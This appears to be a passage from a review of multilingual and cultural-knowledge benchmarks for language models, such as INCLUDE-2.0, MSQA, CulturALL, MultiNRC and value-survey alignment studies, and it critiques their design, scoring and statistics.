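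A much larger successor, *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November 2026. It covers 91 languages and 86 countries with over 220,000 questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 translated every question into English and sorted the questions into four types: those with the same answer everywhere, those whose answer depends on local rules, those about widely documented regional facts, and those about facts found mainly in local sources. On a sample of 100 questions, GPT-5.5's labels matched human ones about 80% of the time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in the original languages for some of the 23 models.

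| Model | Same answer everywhere | Widely documented regional facts | Facts mainly in local sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1 | 86.4 | 75.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7 | 86.1 | 72.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0 | 83.3 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64.3 | 62.7 | 43.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.7 | 65.4 | 45.3 |

Every model did worse on facts from local sources than on widely documented ones, and the gap averaged 14.5 points for the four commercial models. Some of this gap may come from the labelling, because a model that sorts questions by how obscure they seem will tend to put hard ones in the local-source group.

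The 23 models rank almost the same on questions with the same answer everywhere as on facts from local sources, with a Spearman correlation of 0.96 between their average scores. The models vary widely in strength, which raises this figure, but it is still evidence against obscure local facts being the whole reason for SwedishFacts' low agreement, because the facts here are obscure too and only the format is different. Some models of similar strength do change order. Qwen3-32B beats Llama 3.1 70B by 7.6 points on questions with the same answer everywhere but trails it by 2.2 on facts from local sources. Llama has more than twice as many parameters, which may help it store rare facts, or its training data may have contained more of them.

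Averages over many languages could hide a model's strength in one country, so Romanou and colleagues also ranked the models separately in each language. The median correlation between these rankings and the overall one was 0.95. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best model overall, came first in 55 languages. Another model scored higher in 36, though only 8 of those differences were statistically significant. The lowest correlation, 0.007, was for Oromo, an Ethiopian language in which the top model got 27.0% of the answers right, barely better than guessing. The Oromo ranking is therefore almost pure noise and doesn't show that exams in Oromo measure a different ability.

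The four commercial models scored higher in the original languages than on the English translations. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the average difference was 8.5 points. Most of the open models did better in English. Translation may explain part of the original languages' advantage, because language and linguistics is the largest subject in the benchmark, and a question about spelling or grammar can stop making sense in English.

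On 13.6% of the questions about regional facts, the 23 models together did no better than chance in either language. The share reached 34.2% for Ghana and 30.0% for Nigeria. Romanou and colleagues interpret this as missing knowledge, but on about half of these questions from Ghana and Nigeria, the models scored significantly below chance. Plausible wrong options or errors in the answer key can cause that. Errors in the answer key would also make the tests look more distinctive than they are.

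### Agreement with human judgements

Another way to compare translated and local tests is to check which better predicts what users think of the models. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind the overlap study, did this alongside a census of benchmarks in *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*. They used human judgements from Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena. Users' votes there give each model an Elo score, a rating from chess that rises when the model wins a comparison, and rises more if the opponent is strong. They correlated the benchmark scores of 30 open models, most of them small, with the models' separate Elo scores for five languages as of 30 December 2024.

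In Chinese, the Elo ranking correlated at 0.68 with CMMLU, a set of questions from Chinese exams, but at only 0.47 with machine-translated MMLU and 0.49 with Global MMLU. Wu and colleagues conclude that localised benchmarks are crucial, but this comparison rests on one local test in one language. It also covers only 30 models, so the 0.68 correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.42 to 0.84, and the 0.47 correlation from about 0.13 to 0.72. The difference between them is somewhat more certain than these ranges suggest because both correlations come from the same models.

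Two translated tests agreed with the votes better than the Chinese exams did. The correlation was 0.82 for ARC, which contains school science questions, and 0.86 for MGSM. Translation therefore can't be the main reason for translated MMLU's weak result. Translated MMLU's correlations in the other four languages were lower still, between 0.30 and 0.40, which is surprising for models that differ so much in strength. These mostly small models may have handled the MMLU questions in a way that made their scores unreliable.

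Thellmann and colleagues object that the analysis doesn't control for general model strength. The Chinese exams may predict the votes better because they measure general strength more cleanly than translated MMLU does, not because of their Chinese content. A regression that included model size and a reading score, like the one in the Nordic and Baltic study, would have been a useful check.

The votes do differ by language in ways that a local test could detect. Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B-Chat ranked 9th of the 30 models in Chinese but 24th in Spanish. Exam questions may not be the best way to detect these differences, though. According to Wu and colleagues, writing tasks make up 30–45% of user requests in each of the six languages they examined, and neither CMMLU nor translated MMLU tests writing.

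## Tests of local cultural knowledge on current models

School exams and citizenship tests are meant for people, and most of the answers are in textbooks or official guides. Several research groups have instead written questions to find gaps in what language models know about particular cultures. Models do much worse on these questions, either because they lack the facts or because they fail to use facts they know.

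### MSQA

*MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 1,064 short-answer questions in 11 languages. Native speakers wrote the questions from local sources such as legal databases, dictionaries, forums and folklore websites. One Malay question asks how many times the Murut Kolor, a people of Borneo, strike the gong at the end of a funeral for a man and for a woman.

Each model answered every question five times. The main score, F, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on all questions and one on only those the model tried to answer. If C is the share of correct answers and N the share of non-answers, this simplifies to

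$$F = \frac{2C}{2 - N}$$

A non-answer therefore lowers the F-score less than a wrong answer does. Claude Opus 4.7 got 39.5% of the questions right and gave no answer to 38.8%, so its F-score is 2 × 39.5/(2 − 0.388) = 49.0. The table shows some of the results from July 2026. The last four columns are F-scores for single languages.

| Model | Correct (%) | No answer (%) | F, all languages | English | Chinese | Korean | Japanese |
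|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9 | 2.6 | 68.7 | 74.9 | 56.8 | 73.9 | 52.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1 | 1.7 | 55.6 | 58.8 | 44.5 | 62.4 | 48.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1 | 17.8 | 52.8 | 62.1 | 43.9 | 56.4 | 35.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50.4 | 1.6 | 50.8 | 60.5 | 50.9 | 45.8 | 34.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.5 | 38.8 | 49.0 | 58.4 | 11.3 | 62.8 | 42.0 |
| Doubao 2.0 Pro (high) | 43.6 | 3.1 | 44.3 | 53.3 | 55.7 | 34.0 | 27.6 |
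| MiniMax-M2.5 | 24.9 | 9.8 | 26.2 | 32.4 | 27.0 | 12.6 | 10.3 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that fluency in a language creates an "illusion of cultural alignment", because a model can write good Thai with little knowledge of Thailand. They cite Opus 4.7's very low scores in Chinese (11.3) and Thai (16.9) as a sign of uneven cultural coverage. But its predecessor, Opus 4.6, scored 43.9 and 51.0 in the same languages. The newer version is unlikely to have lost that much knowledge, so it probably declined to answer many of the Chinese and Thai questions.

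### Difficulty and scoring

The team selected questions for difficulty, so Gemini's score of 68.7 doesn't mean it knows about two thirds of what there is to know about these cultures. They ran GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and ByteDance's Doubao five times on each candidate question and flagged those that the models answered correctly in more than three runs. Reviewers could then rewrite, replace or relabel the flagged questions. Such screening tends to penalise models that resemble the ones used to screen, since they are likely to have the same gaps. None of the three was a Google model, which may explain part of Gemini's 13-point lead.

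The team didn't make the questions equally hard in every language either. They say the Thai and Portuguese questions are easier on average, while the Japanese set has more questions about obscure history and beliefs. English was the best language for only three of the 21 models, although English text dominates most training data. Nine of the languages have only 80 to 95 questions each, so a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Comparing different models in the same language is therefore safer than comparing one model's scores across languages.

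Gemini 3.1 Pro also graded all the answers, including its own. Models can favour their own answers when grading. In *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked itself above Gemini 3.1 Pro, whereas human graders preferred Gemini. MSQA leaves less room for such bias because the judge only checks whether a reply contains the stored answer. People checked 600 of Gemini's gradings and agreed with 98% of them, with the same rate for its gradings of its own answers, so bias can't plausibly explain a 13-point lead. The check covered only nine widely spoken languages, though, and model judges may be less reliable in others. *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a collection of riddles from many communities, recommends extra review by native speakers where agreement with human labels is low, as it is for Swahili in Kenya.

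Some of the benchmark's answers may be wrong. Chen and colleagues illustrate a model's mistake with a question about when Brazil became a kingdom, but they print the correct answer as 1916 instead of 1815. If the benchmark file contains the same error, a model that answers 1815 is marked wrong.

### Comparison with SimpleQA

To show that MSQA measures something new, Chen and colleagues compared its ranking of models with those from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions in English, and Chinese SimpleQA, its counterpart written in Chinese. Qwen3.5-Plus ranked second on both but eighth on MSQA. GPT-5.2 ranked seventh on SimpleQA and third on MSQA. The comparison covers only the few models with scores on all three tests.

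These shifts in rank reflect small differences in score. In the full MSQA results, GPT-5.2 scored 45.4 and Qwen3.5-Plus scored 40.4, so the five places between them represent a gap of 5 points. In an earlier check on 15 models, each score had a margin of error of about 2.5 points.

The comparison also doesn't test the paper's main claim. SimpleQA measures knowledge of facts in English, and Chinese SimpleQA does the same in Chinese, so neither measures fluency across languages. The shifts show that a model's knowledge of one set of facts only partly predicts its knowledge of another. A translated benchmark or a translation test would have measured multilingual skill better.

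Noise probably isn't the main reason for the disagreement. In the same check on 15 models, the rankings from two halves of MSQA correlated at 0.94, so the test as a whole is quite reliable.

### Confidence and repeated attempts

Chen and colleagues also asked models to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. They sorted the answers into ten bins by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

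$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{10} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_k - \text{confidence}_k\bigr|$$

Here n is the number of answers and n_k the number in bin k. A model that reports 95% confidence in every answer and gets 45% right has an error of 50 points. GPT-5.2 had the lowest error, 34.1, and Qwen3-Next had 68.2. When they reported more than 90% confidence, most models were right only 20–50% of the time.

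Selecting hard questions can create such a pattern by itself. Suppose a model is 90% confident about each of 100 questions and gets 90 of them right, so its confidence matches its accuracy. If a benchmark keeps the 10 questions the model got wrong and only 10 of those it got right, the same model looks badly overconfident, with 90% confidence and 50% accuracy. The experiment also doesn't compare the results with those on general questions of similar difficulty. It shows that users shouldn't rely on a model's stated confidence about obscure local facts, but not that models are especially overconfident about culture.

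In another experiment, models answered each question up to 32 times. Gemini scored much higher when a question counted as correct if any attempt was right. Users couldn't get this accuracy, because they would need to know the answer to pick the right attempt. But when answers are too specific to guess, occasional success suggests that the model has learned some of these facts and can't recall them reliably, perhaps because they appeared too rarely in its training data.

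### English sources and local text

Chen and colleagues searched the English web for answers to MSQA's 913 non-English questions and found direct evidence for only 43 of them, or 4.7%. If the answers were widely available in English, a low score in Thai might only reflect weak Thai. The search may have missed some evidence, and it can't show what was in any model's training data. Gemini answered about two thirds of the non-English questions correctly. Unless the search missed a great deal, Gemini must have learned most of those answers from text in other languages.

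Translating the questions into English raised accuracy from 21.1% to 25.5%. Web search on the original questions gave 25.9%, and search combined with translation gave 25.8%. The paper doesn't say which models produced these figures, and the 21.1% baseline is below every model's accuracy in the main results, so the setup must have been different. The modest gain from translation suggests that weak language skills cause some of the errors but not most of them.

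A small experiment with French questions also suggests that training on local text helps. CroissantLLM, a French-oriented model with 1.7 billion parameters, answered 11 of 84 questions correctly (13.1%), while the general multilingual Qwen3 model of the same size answered 3 (3.6%). The two models differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence.

### Local knowledge in everyday situations

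MSQA mostly tests recall of facts. *CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can use such facts, with 2,610 everyday scenarios in 14 languages about 51 countries and regions. One scenario, written in Chinese, concerns flowers in late August. The model has to work out which festival is coming up, recall what different flowers symbolise and suggest something suitable. Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search scored highest, at 44.48%. Without search, Gemini scored 37.9%, GPT-5 37.6% and Claude Opus 4 36.7%.

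Scores were low partly because of how the questions were made. Lin and colleagues tried each draft question on three older models, and if two or more answered correctly, annotators tried to make it harder. They could replace a familiar place with an obscure one, add conditions or combine two facts in one question. Using obscure places tests rarer facts, while the other changes demand more reasoning, so the total score can't show which of the two causes the models to fail. The team also removed questions that all 15 tested configurations answered correctly.

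Some of the content may not be very local. Many draft questions came from posts on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network, found by searching in Chinese for topics in each country. GPT-4o translated the posts and turned them into questions. The annotators for Korean, Spanish, English and Japanese were Chinese speakers of those languages. A question in Spanish may therefore reflect what interests Chinese visitors to Spain more than what Spaniards consider common knowledge.

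*MultiNRC* (Fabbri, Mares and colleagues, 2025) combines local knowledge with reasoning in 1,055 questions written by native speakers of French, Spanish and Chinese. In one question, a traveller wants to be in Cancún for Candelaria in 2026 and have two full weekends at the beach. The model has to know that Candelaria is on 2 February and then find suitable flight dates. Other questions involve grammar, puns, or calculations that use local units and customs.

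*MultiNRC* includes only questions that at least three of five leading models got wrong. This rule capped those five models' average score on the included questions at 40% in the selection round. The best of the 14 models in the paper, OpenAI's o3-pro, scored 49.0%, and the paper presents the fact that no model scored above 50% as a sign of how far models have to go. The top score on Scale AI's *MultiNRC* leaderboard has since risen to 65.2%.

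The results from the other two benchmarks are also out of date. Lin and colleagues tested models that led the rankings in August 2025, and the MSQA results don't include GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4. A newer test suggests that the latest models know some kinds of local facts very well. In *AusClinBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra Pro correctly answered 92.7% of 137 questions about current Australian clinical policy. However, health authorities publish these policies in English, so the result is weak evidence of how well models know, for example, funeral customs in Borneo.

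### Why translation helps on some tests and hurts on others

Translating questions into English raised scores slightly on MSQA but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on CulturALL from 44.5% to 36.4%. Lin and colleagues suggest that translation loses cultural nuances. A more specific explanation is that CulturALL's scenarios deliberately omit explicit hints about their location. A question in Japanese about a wedding gift is probably about Japan, but the English version could be about almost anywhere. Gemini also had web search in this comparison, and English queries may have led it to less useful pages.

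On MultiNRC, translating the mathematics questions into English raised accuracy by about 10 points on average (19 for Spanish, 12.5 for Chinese and only 1 for French). Translation made little difference on questions about traditions. Fabbri and colleagues argue that models can recall the facts needed for the mathematics more easily in English, whereas they often lack the facts about traditions in both languages. Selecting questions that models had failed may explain part of the gain, because models that fail a question partly by chance tend to do better on any new version of it. But the questions about traditions were selected the same way and showed no such gain, which supports their explanation.

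*The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) finds that models generally reason better in English than in the language of the question, but that translating the question sometimes introduces avoidable errors. The net effect should therefore depend on how much reasoning a question needs and how much of its meaning is lost in translation.

### Knowledge of a country and skill in its language

Asking about several countries in several languages is the best way to separate knowledge of a country from skill in its language. In *Do You Know About My Nation?*, Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) did this with 1,760 monuments, national parks, political leaders and wars from nine countries. They wrote multiple-choice questions about locations and dates and translated them into seven languages. The main results cover eight older models, of which GPT-4 was the strongest.

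The models did better in English, German, Spanish and Russian than in Hindi, Japanese and Chinese, sometimes by a wide margin. Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, correctly located 93% of the monuments in English but only 20% in Hindi, which is worse than guessing. It had learned where most of the monuments were but couldn't use that knowledge in Hindi. Even GPT-4 was inconsistent across languages. Of the monuments it could locate in at least one language, it located 63% in all seven.

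Yet averaged over all languages, the models often did better on questions about India, Japan and China than on questions about Germany or Spain. GPT-4 got nearly 80% right for China and India, about the same as for the United States. A model can thus answer many questions about a country correctly while handling its main language badly.

The comparison between countries is rough, because some countries' questions may be easier. More importantly, Tanwar and colleagues took their lists from English Wikipedia, so the models' developers had access to English text about every monument and war. The separation between country and language may be much weaker for facts found mainly in local sources, as most of MSQA's seem to be.

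### Web search and longer reasoning

If models fail because they lack facts, web search should help. On CulturALL, it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 6.6 points and Qwen-Max's by 0.3, but lowered that of the open model Qwen3-235B by 1.2. On MSQA, GPT-5.2 and Doubao 2.0 Lite gained 4 to 5 points with search, while DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed at 18.5%. The same DeepSeek model got 39.0% right in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The team left Gemini 3.1 Pro out of this experiment because they couldn't connect it to their search system.

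Every MSQA question comes with the address of a source, so such small gains don't show that the facts are absent from the web. The search may have returned the wrong pages, or the models may have misread the right ones. Giving the models the source page would show which explanation is right.

*CultureScope* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) similarly added one, two or three pieces of cultural information to the prompt. Models were less accurate with a small amount of information than with none, and improved only when they received enough relevant information. One fact about a custom may distract a model if the question depends on a different fact.

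Longer reasoning has also had mixed results. On CulturALL, Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search scored 5.2 points higher in its full reasoning mode than in a minimal one. GPT-5 scored between 37.2% and 37.6% at every reasoning level, and Claude Opus 4 gained only 0.2 points when it reasoned before answering. *mSCoRe* (2026), a multilingual test of common sense, finds that models trained to reason still struggle with cultural questions.

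Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B with and without written reasoning. On questions in Chinese about Chinese culture, reasoning raised accuracy from 83.8% to 89.3%. On questions in Spanish about Spanish-speaking cultures, it rose only from 71.3% to 73.4%. They conclude that reasoning can't replace missing knowledge, and that it helped more with Chinese culture because Qwen had seen more Chinese text. This is plausible, but they didn't test directly which facts the model lacked.

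They also conclude that multilingual training doesn't necessarily improve cultural understanding, because PolyLM, a model trained on many languages, did far worse than Qwen models of similar size. Even on English questions about Spanish-speaking cultures, PolyLM's 13-billion-parameter version got 45.8% right, compared with 87.0% for the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. But PolyLM is an older and much weaker model, so the comparison shows little about the value of multilingual training.

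### Missing facts or a missing skill

Comparing MSQA's rankings in different languages gives the strongest evidence that exposure to local text matters. In the published scores, the 21 models rank in almost the same order on Korean questions as on Japanese ones, with a Spearman correlation of 0.96. The Korean ranking also correlates at 0.88 with both the Malay and the French rankings, but at only 0.33 with the Chinese ranking. Excluding Claude Opus 4.7, which gave many non-answers, raises the correlation with the Chinese ranking to 0.51.

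On Chinese questions, the six models just behind Gemini 3.1 Pro all come from ByteDance or DeepSeek, Chinese companies that presumably train on more Chinese text than their American rivals. None of the six is among the top six on Korean questions. If a general skill at cultural questions explained their success in Chinese, they should have done equally well on Korea and Japan. ByteDance researchers helped build MSQA, but its screening against Doubao and DeepSeek-V3 should have hurt these models.

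The high correlations among the other languages could reflect either a general ability that helps everywhere or a separate skill at cultural questions. To tell the two explanations apart, one would need scores for the same 21 models on a general test with short written answers.

There is better evidence that models sometimes fail to apply facts they have. The most direct evidence comes from NormAd's etiquette stories, on which models from 2024 made mistakes even when the prompt contained the relevant rule. One MultiNRC question requires the model to work out from clues that today is the Dragon Boat Festival of 2021 and then count the days from tomorrow to the Mid-Autumn Festival. OpenAI's o3 identified both dates correctly but answered 98 days instead of the stored answer of 99, because it didn't count the first day, which may not be a mistake.

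However, counting days and planning a trip around a holiday are general skills, so failures on such questions are weak evidence for a distinct cultural ability. A better test would first check whether the model can state each fact on its own, then count errors only on scenarios whose facts it stated correctly. If models still failed far more often on these scenarios than on equally complex ones without cultural content, that would suggest that applying cultural knowledge is a separate skill.

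## Comparisons with surveys of values and norms

Questions about values, such as whether abortion is ever justifiable, have no right answer to score a model against, so researchers compare models' answers with those that people give in opinion surveys. The most common source is the World Values Survey, which asks representative samples in many countries about religion, family, politics and trust. Researchers consider a model better "aligned" with a country when its answers are closer to those of the country's population.

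### How to compare a model with a population

A population's answers form a distribution, such as 80% in favour and 20% against, so a single answer from the model isn't enough for a comparison. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 40% will appear to answer "yes" every time if the evaluation takes only its most probable answer. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) points out that some evaluations use only the most probable answer or one random sample.

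Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, ask a model to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic. Another model then labels each imagined reply as for, against or neither. The share in favour leaves out replies labelled neither, so if seven are for, one is against and two are neither, it is 7/(7 + 1), or 87.5%. The researchers compare these shares with those of real respondents. Here is an invented example with five questions.

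| Question | Danes in favour | Americans in favour | Model's imagined people in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% | 88% |
| B | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| C | 50% | 80% | 70% |
| D | 30% | 50% | 60% |
| E | 10% | 40% | 50% |

The model puts the five questions in the same order as the Danes do, so its Spearman correlation is 1 with Denmark, compared with 0.7 with the United States. But its percentages differ from the Danish ones by an average of 18 points and from the American ones by only 14. The model's answers are therefore closer to Denmark's by rank correlation but closer to the United States' by average difference. Rystrøm and colleagues use the rank correlation, which does not reflect that the model's imagined people are far too favourable to D and E.

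A high correlation with one country's answers also doesn't show that a model has learned that country's values in particular. The countries in the study mostly correlate with one another at 0.7 to 0.95, because some positions are popular almost everywhere. The best models reached about 0.7 with their target populations, so copying another country's answers would often have given a higher correlation.

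The surveys are an imperfect standard. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), which uses the European Social Survey, describes a debate about whether such surveys can compare values across cultures. If "respect for authority" means obeying the police in one country and listening to grandparents in another, equal support for it doesn't show that people in both countries hold the same value.

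### Language skill and local values

Rystrøm and colleagues tested whether models that are better at a language also agree more with the people who speak it. They used nine models from three families: Google's Gemma, the Allen Institute's OLMo and OpenAI's GPT series from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o. They wrote the prompts in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese and never named a country, reasoning that users rarely state their nationality. (*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) studies prompts that do name the country.) Each model received 300 prompts per language, of which between 111 and 299 produced usable answers.

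They analysed the results with a mixed-effects regression, which suits data with many measurements of each model. In simplified form, it is

$$\text{alignment} = \alpha_{\text{model}} + \beta_1 \times \text{consistency} + \beta_2 \times \text{language skill} + \text{error}$$

α gives each model its own starting level. Consistency is how well a model's repeated answers on the same topic agree, and language skill is its score on multilingual benchmarks. The regression estimates a separate β₂ for every combination of family and language. A positive β₂ means alignment rises with language skill.

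| Family | Danish | Dutch | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | positive | positive | positive | positive |
| OLMo | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.07 (not significant) | 0.01 (not significant) |
| OpenAI | 0.05 (not significant) | 0.05 (not significant) | −0.24 | −0.30 |

Rystrøm and colleagues conclude that better language skills don't guarantee better cultural alignment. They suggest that small models gain from learning to follow instructions in a language, and that beyond some point the preferences of developers and annotators matter more. However, with nine models in three families, each figure in the table is roughly the slope of a line through about three points. That is enough to show that the two scores don't always rise together, but too little to estimate how strongly they correlate across models in general.

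The results also changed considerably between versions of the paper. In an earlier version, which covered only the Gemma and OpenAI models, Rystrøm and colleagues reported a positive coefficient for OpenAI's models in English (0.11), whereas the published coefficient is negative. Five of the six models in the earlier version agreed more with American than with Dutch values when answering in Dutch, and none favoured American values in Portuguese. In the published version, none of the nine models favoured American values in Dutch, and all nine did in Portuguese. Among other changes, the researchers had replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4.1 mini as the model that labels the replies. The newer labels are probably better, since they matched human labels for 91% of 200 statements. Still, these reversals are a reason to be cautious about small differences in any such score.

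### Knowledge of customs and respect for them

Kang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AdaCultureSafe*, tested whether a model that knows a custom treats it more respectfully. They used about 4,800 short descriptions of customs in 22 countries, and generated five multiple-choice questions and five provocative requests for each. For the description of "face", the Chinese concept of honour and reputation, one question is about what the concept means. In the matching request, a foreign consultant in Shanghai asks the model to argue that the Chinese "obsession" with face should give way to Western directness. Two models, Qwen3-Max and GPT-4o mini, graded how respectful the replies were.

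The correlation between knowledge and respect was between −0.05 and 0.03 in all seven models tested, which Kang and colleagues call a decoupling of cultural safety from cultural knowledge. They calculated the correlation across descriptions within each model, so it shows that a model is no more respectful about customs it knows than about customs it doesn't know. Whether benchmarks of knowledge and respect overlap depends instead on whether models that know more are also more respectful.

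The overall scores allow a rough comparison across models.

| Model | Knowledge (% correct) | Respect (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 94.4 | 84.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.2 | 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 92.2 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.4 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1 | 59.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.6 | 55.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.7 | 54.2 |

These two rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.46 and are identical if GPT-4o mini is excluded. Seven models, four of them from the Qwen family, are too few to establish whether the rankings are related, since 0.46 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.9. Qwen3-Max also wrote the questions and helped grade the replies, which may have raised its scores. Still, the table doesn't support the idea that knowledge and respect are unrelated across models.

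Noise is unlikely to explain the near-zero correlation within models. A score based on five questions per description is unreliable, especially when models get about 90% of them right. But even if the reliabilities were only 0.3 for knowledge and 0.5 for respect, correcting for them would raise a correlation of 0.05 to just 0.13. The design of the requests is a more likely reason. The request about face already explains that Chinese colleagues avoid saying "no" in meetings, so a model can reply respectfully without any knowledge of its own, just by resisting the user's framing.

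A training experiment by Kang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer respectful, well-informed replies, using only descriptions of Chinese customs. The model's respect score rose by 12.6 points for China and by an average of 12.0 points across all 22 countries, while its knowledge score hardly changed. The training seems to have changed how the model responds to disparaging requests in general. If respect depended on knowing each culture, the respect score should have risen mainly for China.

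### Noise in value surveys

The main objection to studies of this kind is that a model's answers to value questions may be too unstable to compare with anything. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested 12 models on the ten survey questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which places countries along two axes, one from concern with survival to self-expression and the other from traditional to secular values.

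They measured how much each model's answer to each question varied between ten random runs of the same prompt (σ_seed) and between 30 versions of the prompt (σ_prompt). The versions combined ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "an average human being", with a neutral, friendly or combative tone. They then divided the sum by the variation between the models' average answers:

$$\text{NSR} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{models}}}$$

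If answers on a ten-point scale vary by 0.5 points between runs and 1.0 between prompts, and the models differ from one another by 1.2, the noise-to-signal ratio is (0.5 + 1.0)/1.2 = 1.25. The noise is then larger than the differences the survey is supposed to detect.

The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of 117 combinations of model and question (42%). Three further combinations had no ratio because the models refused to answer. GPT-4o's ratio exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions, while the smaller GPT-4o mini's did so on only two. A change of tone moved Mistral 7B the most, by 2.4 units on the map, which is about the distance between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 under the neutral prompt. Qwen2.5-3B moved by only 0.11 units.

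If alignment scores are this noisy, the noise will weaken their correlation with any other benchmark. Rystrøm and colleagues found signs of the same problem. The models they tested generally answered less consistently than repeated samples of real respondents, and consistency strongly predicted alignment in every language. The apparent lack of a link between language skill and values may therefore be partly due to noise.

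But a survey can still be useful when the ratio is above 1. Adding the two kinds of variation overstates the total if they are independent. Combining them as independent errors lowers the ratio in the example from 1.25 to 0.93, below the threshold. The ratio also describes single answers, and averaging over many prompts removes much of the random variation, though not a bias that all the prompts share. The denominator measures differences between models, not between countries, so if every model gave nearly the same answer, the ratio would be very high even with little noise. The survey could still show that they all resemble Sweden more than Jordan. All ten models that could be placed on the map, including those from China, landed in its self-expression half. Nguyen and Ahmad accept this finding and object mainly to precise claims about a particular model's position. They tested only in English,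 so Chinese prompts might have placed the Chinese models elsewhere on the map.

Another problem is that models refuse to answer some questions. Llama 3.1 8B never answered the questions on homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT, a model adapted to Arabic, never answered the one on national pride. These are among the topics on which countries differ most clearly, so excluding refusals removes some of the most informative questions.

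Changing the prompt affects results on factual tests somewhat less than results on surveys. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) altered the prompts for three tests with fixed answers, one of them cultural, and three surveys of opinions or values. For each question, they calculated the share of prompt versions that produced the model's most common answer. This share averaged 0.85 on the factual tests and 0.79 on the surveys. Changing the order of the options had by far the largest effect, lowering the averages to 0.49 and 0.33. The researchers tracked the correct option when they reordered a factual question, but they don't explain how they matched survey options. If they compared letters, a model that gave the same answer in every order would look inconsistent. Without the option-order results, the averages are 0.91 and 0.86.

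### Stable rankings and what they measure

Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence in *GYROval* that values can be measured more reliably. They gave 20 models 224 everyday scenarios, each with two defensible courses of action. The choice is between religious and secular values on one axis, and between obedience and personal freedom on the other. The model might have to advise someone, act for them, choose on their behalf or judge what another person did.

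The average score depended heavily on the role. Models chose the secular or freedom-oriented option 57% of the time when acting for someone and 80% of the time when judging another person's behaviour. Yet the models' rankings agreed more than chance would predict across roles, topics, two sampling temperatures, and English and Russian. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first or second in every role on both axes. Rankings in the middle were much less stable. T-lite, a Russian model, ranged from 4th to 19th place on the obedience axis depending on its role.

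Stable rankings can also come from a model's tendency to choose an option by its position, regardless of values. In 129 of the 141 scenarios where an automatic check could identify the secular or freedom-oriented option, that option came second, and the order never changed. A model that tends to pick the second option would therefore score high in every role and in both languages. Didenko and colleagues report that a pilot study found no substantial order effect, but no record of the pilot's size survives.

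Questionnaires can have the same weakness. Meyer and colleagues, cited by Didenko and colleagues, gave 56 models 29 psychological questionnaires containing statements with opposite meanings. People who agree that they are tidy usually disagree that they are messy. Correlations between such opposite sets of statements were between −0.69 and −0.82 among people, but between 0.61 and 0.81 among the models. Models that agreed with one set tended to agree with its opposite too, so their answers largely measured how readily they agreed. More questions or more prompts would make such a score more reliable without making it a better measure of values.

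### Disagreement within a country

Most comparisons reduce a country to an average or a percentage. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, use a method from anthropology, cultural consensus theory, that also considers how far people agree with one another. It resembles factor analysis with respondents in place of tests. The researchers correlate every pair of respondents across the questions and look for a single pattern behind the correlations. The strength of the consensus is the share of variance that this pattern explains:

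$$\text{VE} = \frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_r \lambda_r}$$

Each λ value (eigenvalue) is the amount of variance that one pattern explains, and λ₁ is the largest. The method also gives each respondent a "competence" score, which measures how closely their answers match the shared pattern. The group's consensus answer to each question is the average of the respondents' answers, weighted by competence.

Pothugunta and Lalor applied this to World Values Survey data from ten countries, five ethnically mixed and five more homogeneous. For each country, they collected 60 sets of answers by giving ten models six prompts that named the country. The table shows how often the models' consensus answer matched the human one, and how much more variance, in percentage points, the shared pattern explained among models than among people.

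| Subject | Matches, mixed countries | Matches, homogeneous countries | Extra consensus, mixed | Extra consensus, homogeneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 100% | 80% | +17 | +18 |
| Corruption | 80% | 88% | +23 | +12 |
| Science and technology | 36% | 48% | +20 | +15 |
| Happiness and well-being | 44% | 36% | −3 | −31 |

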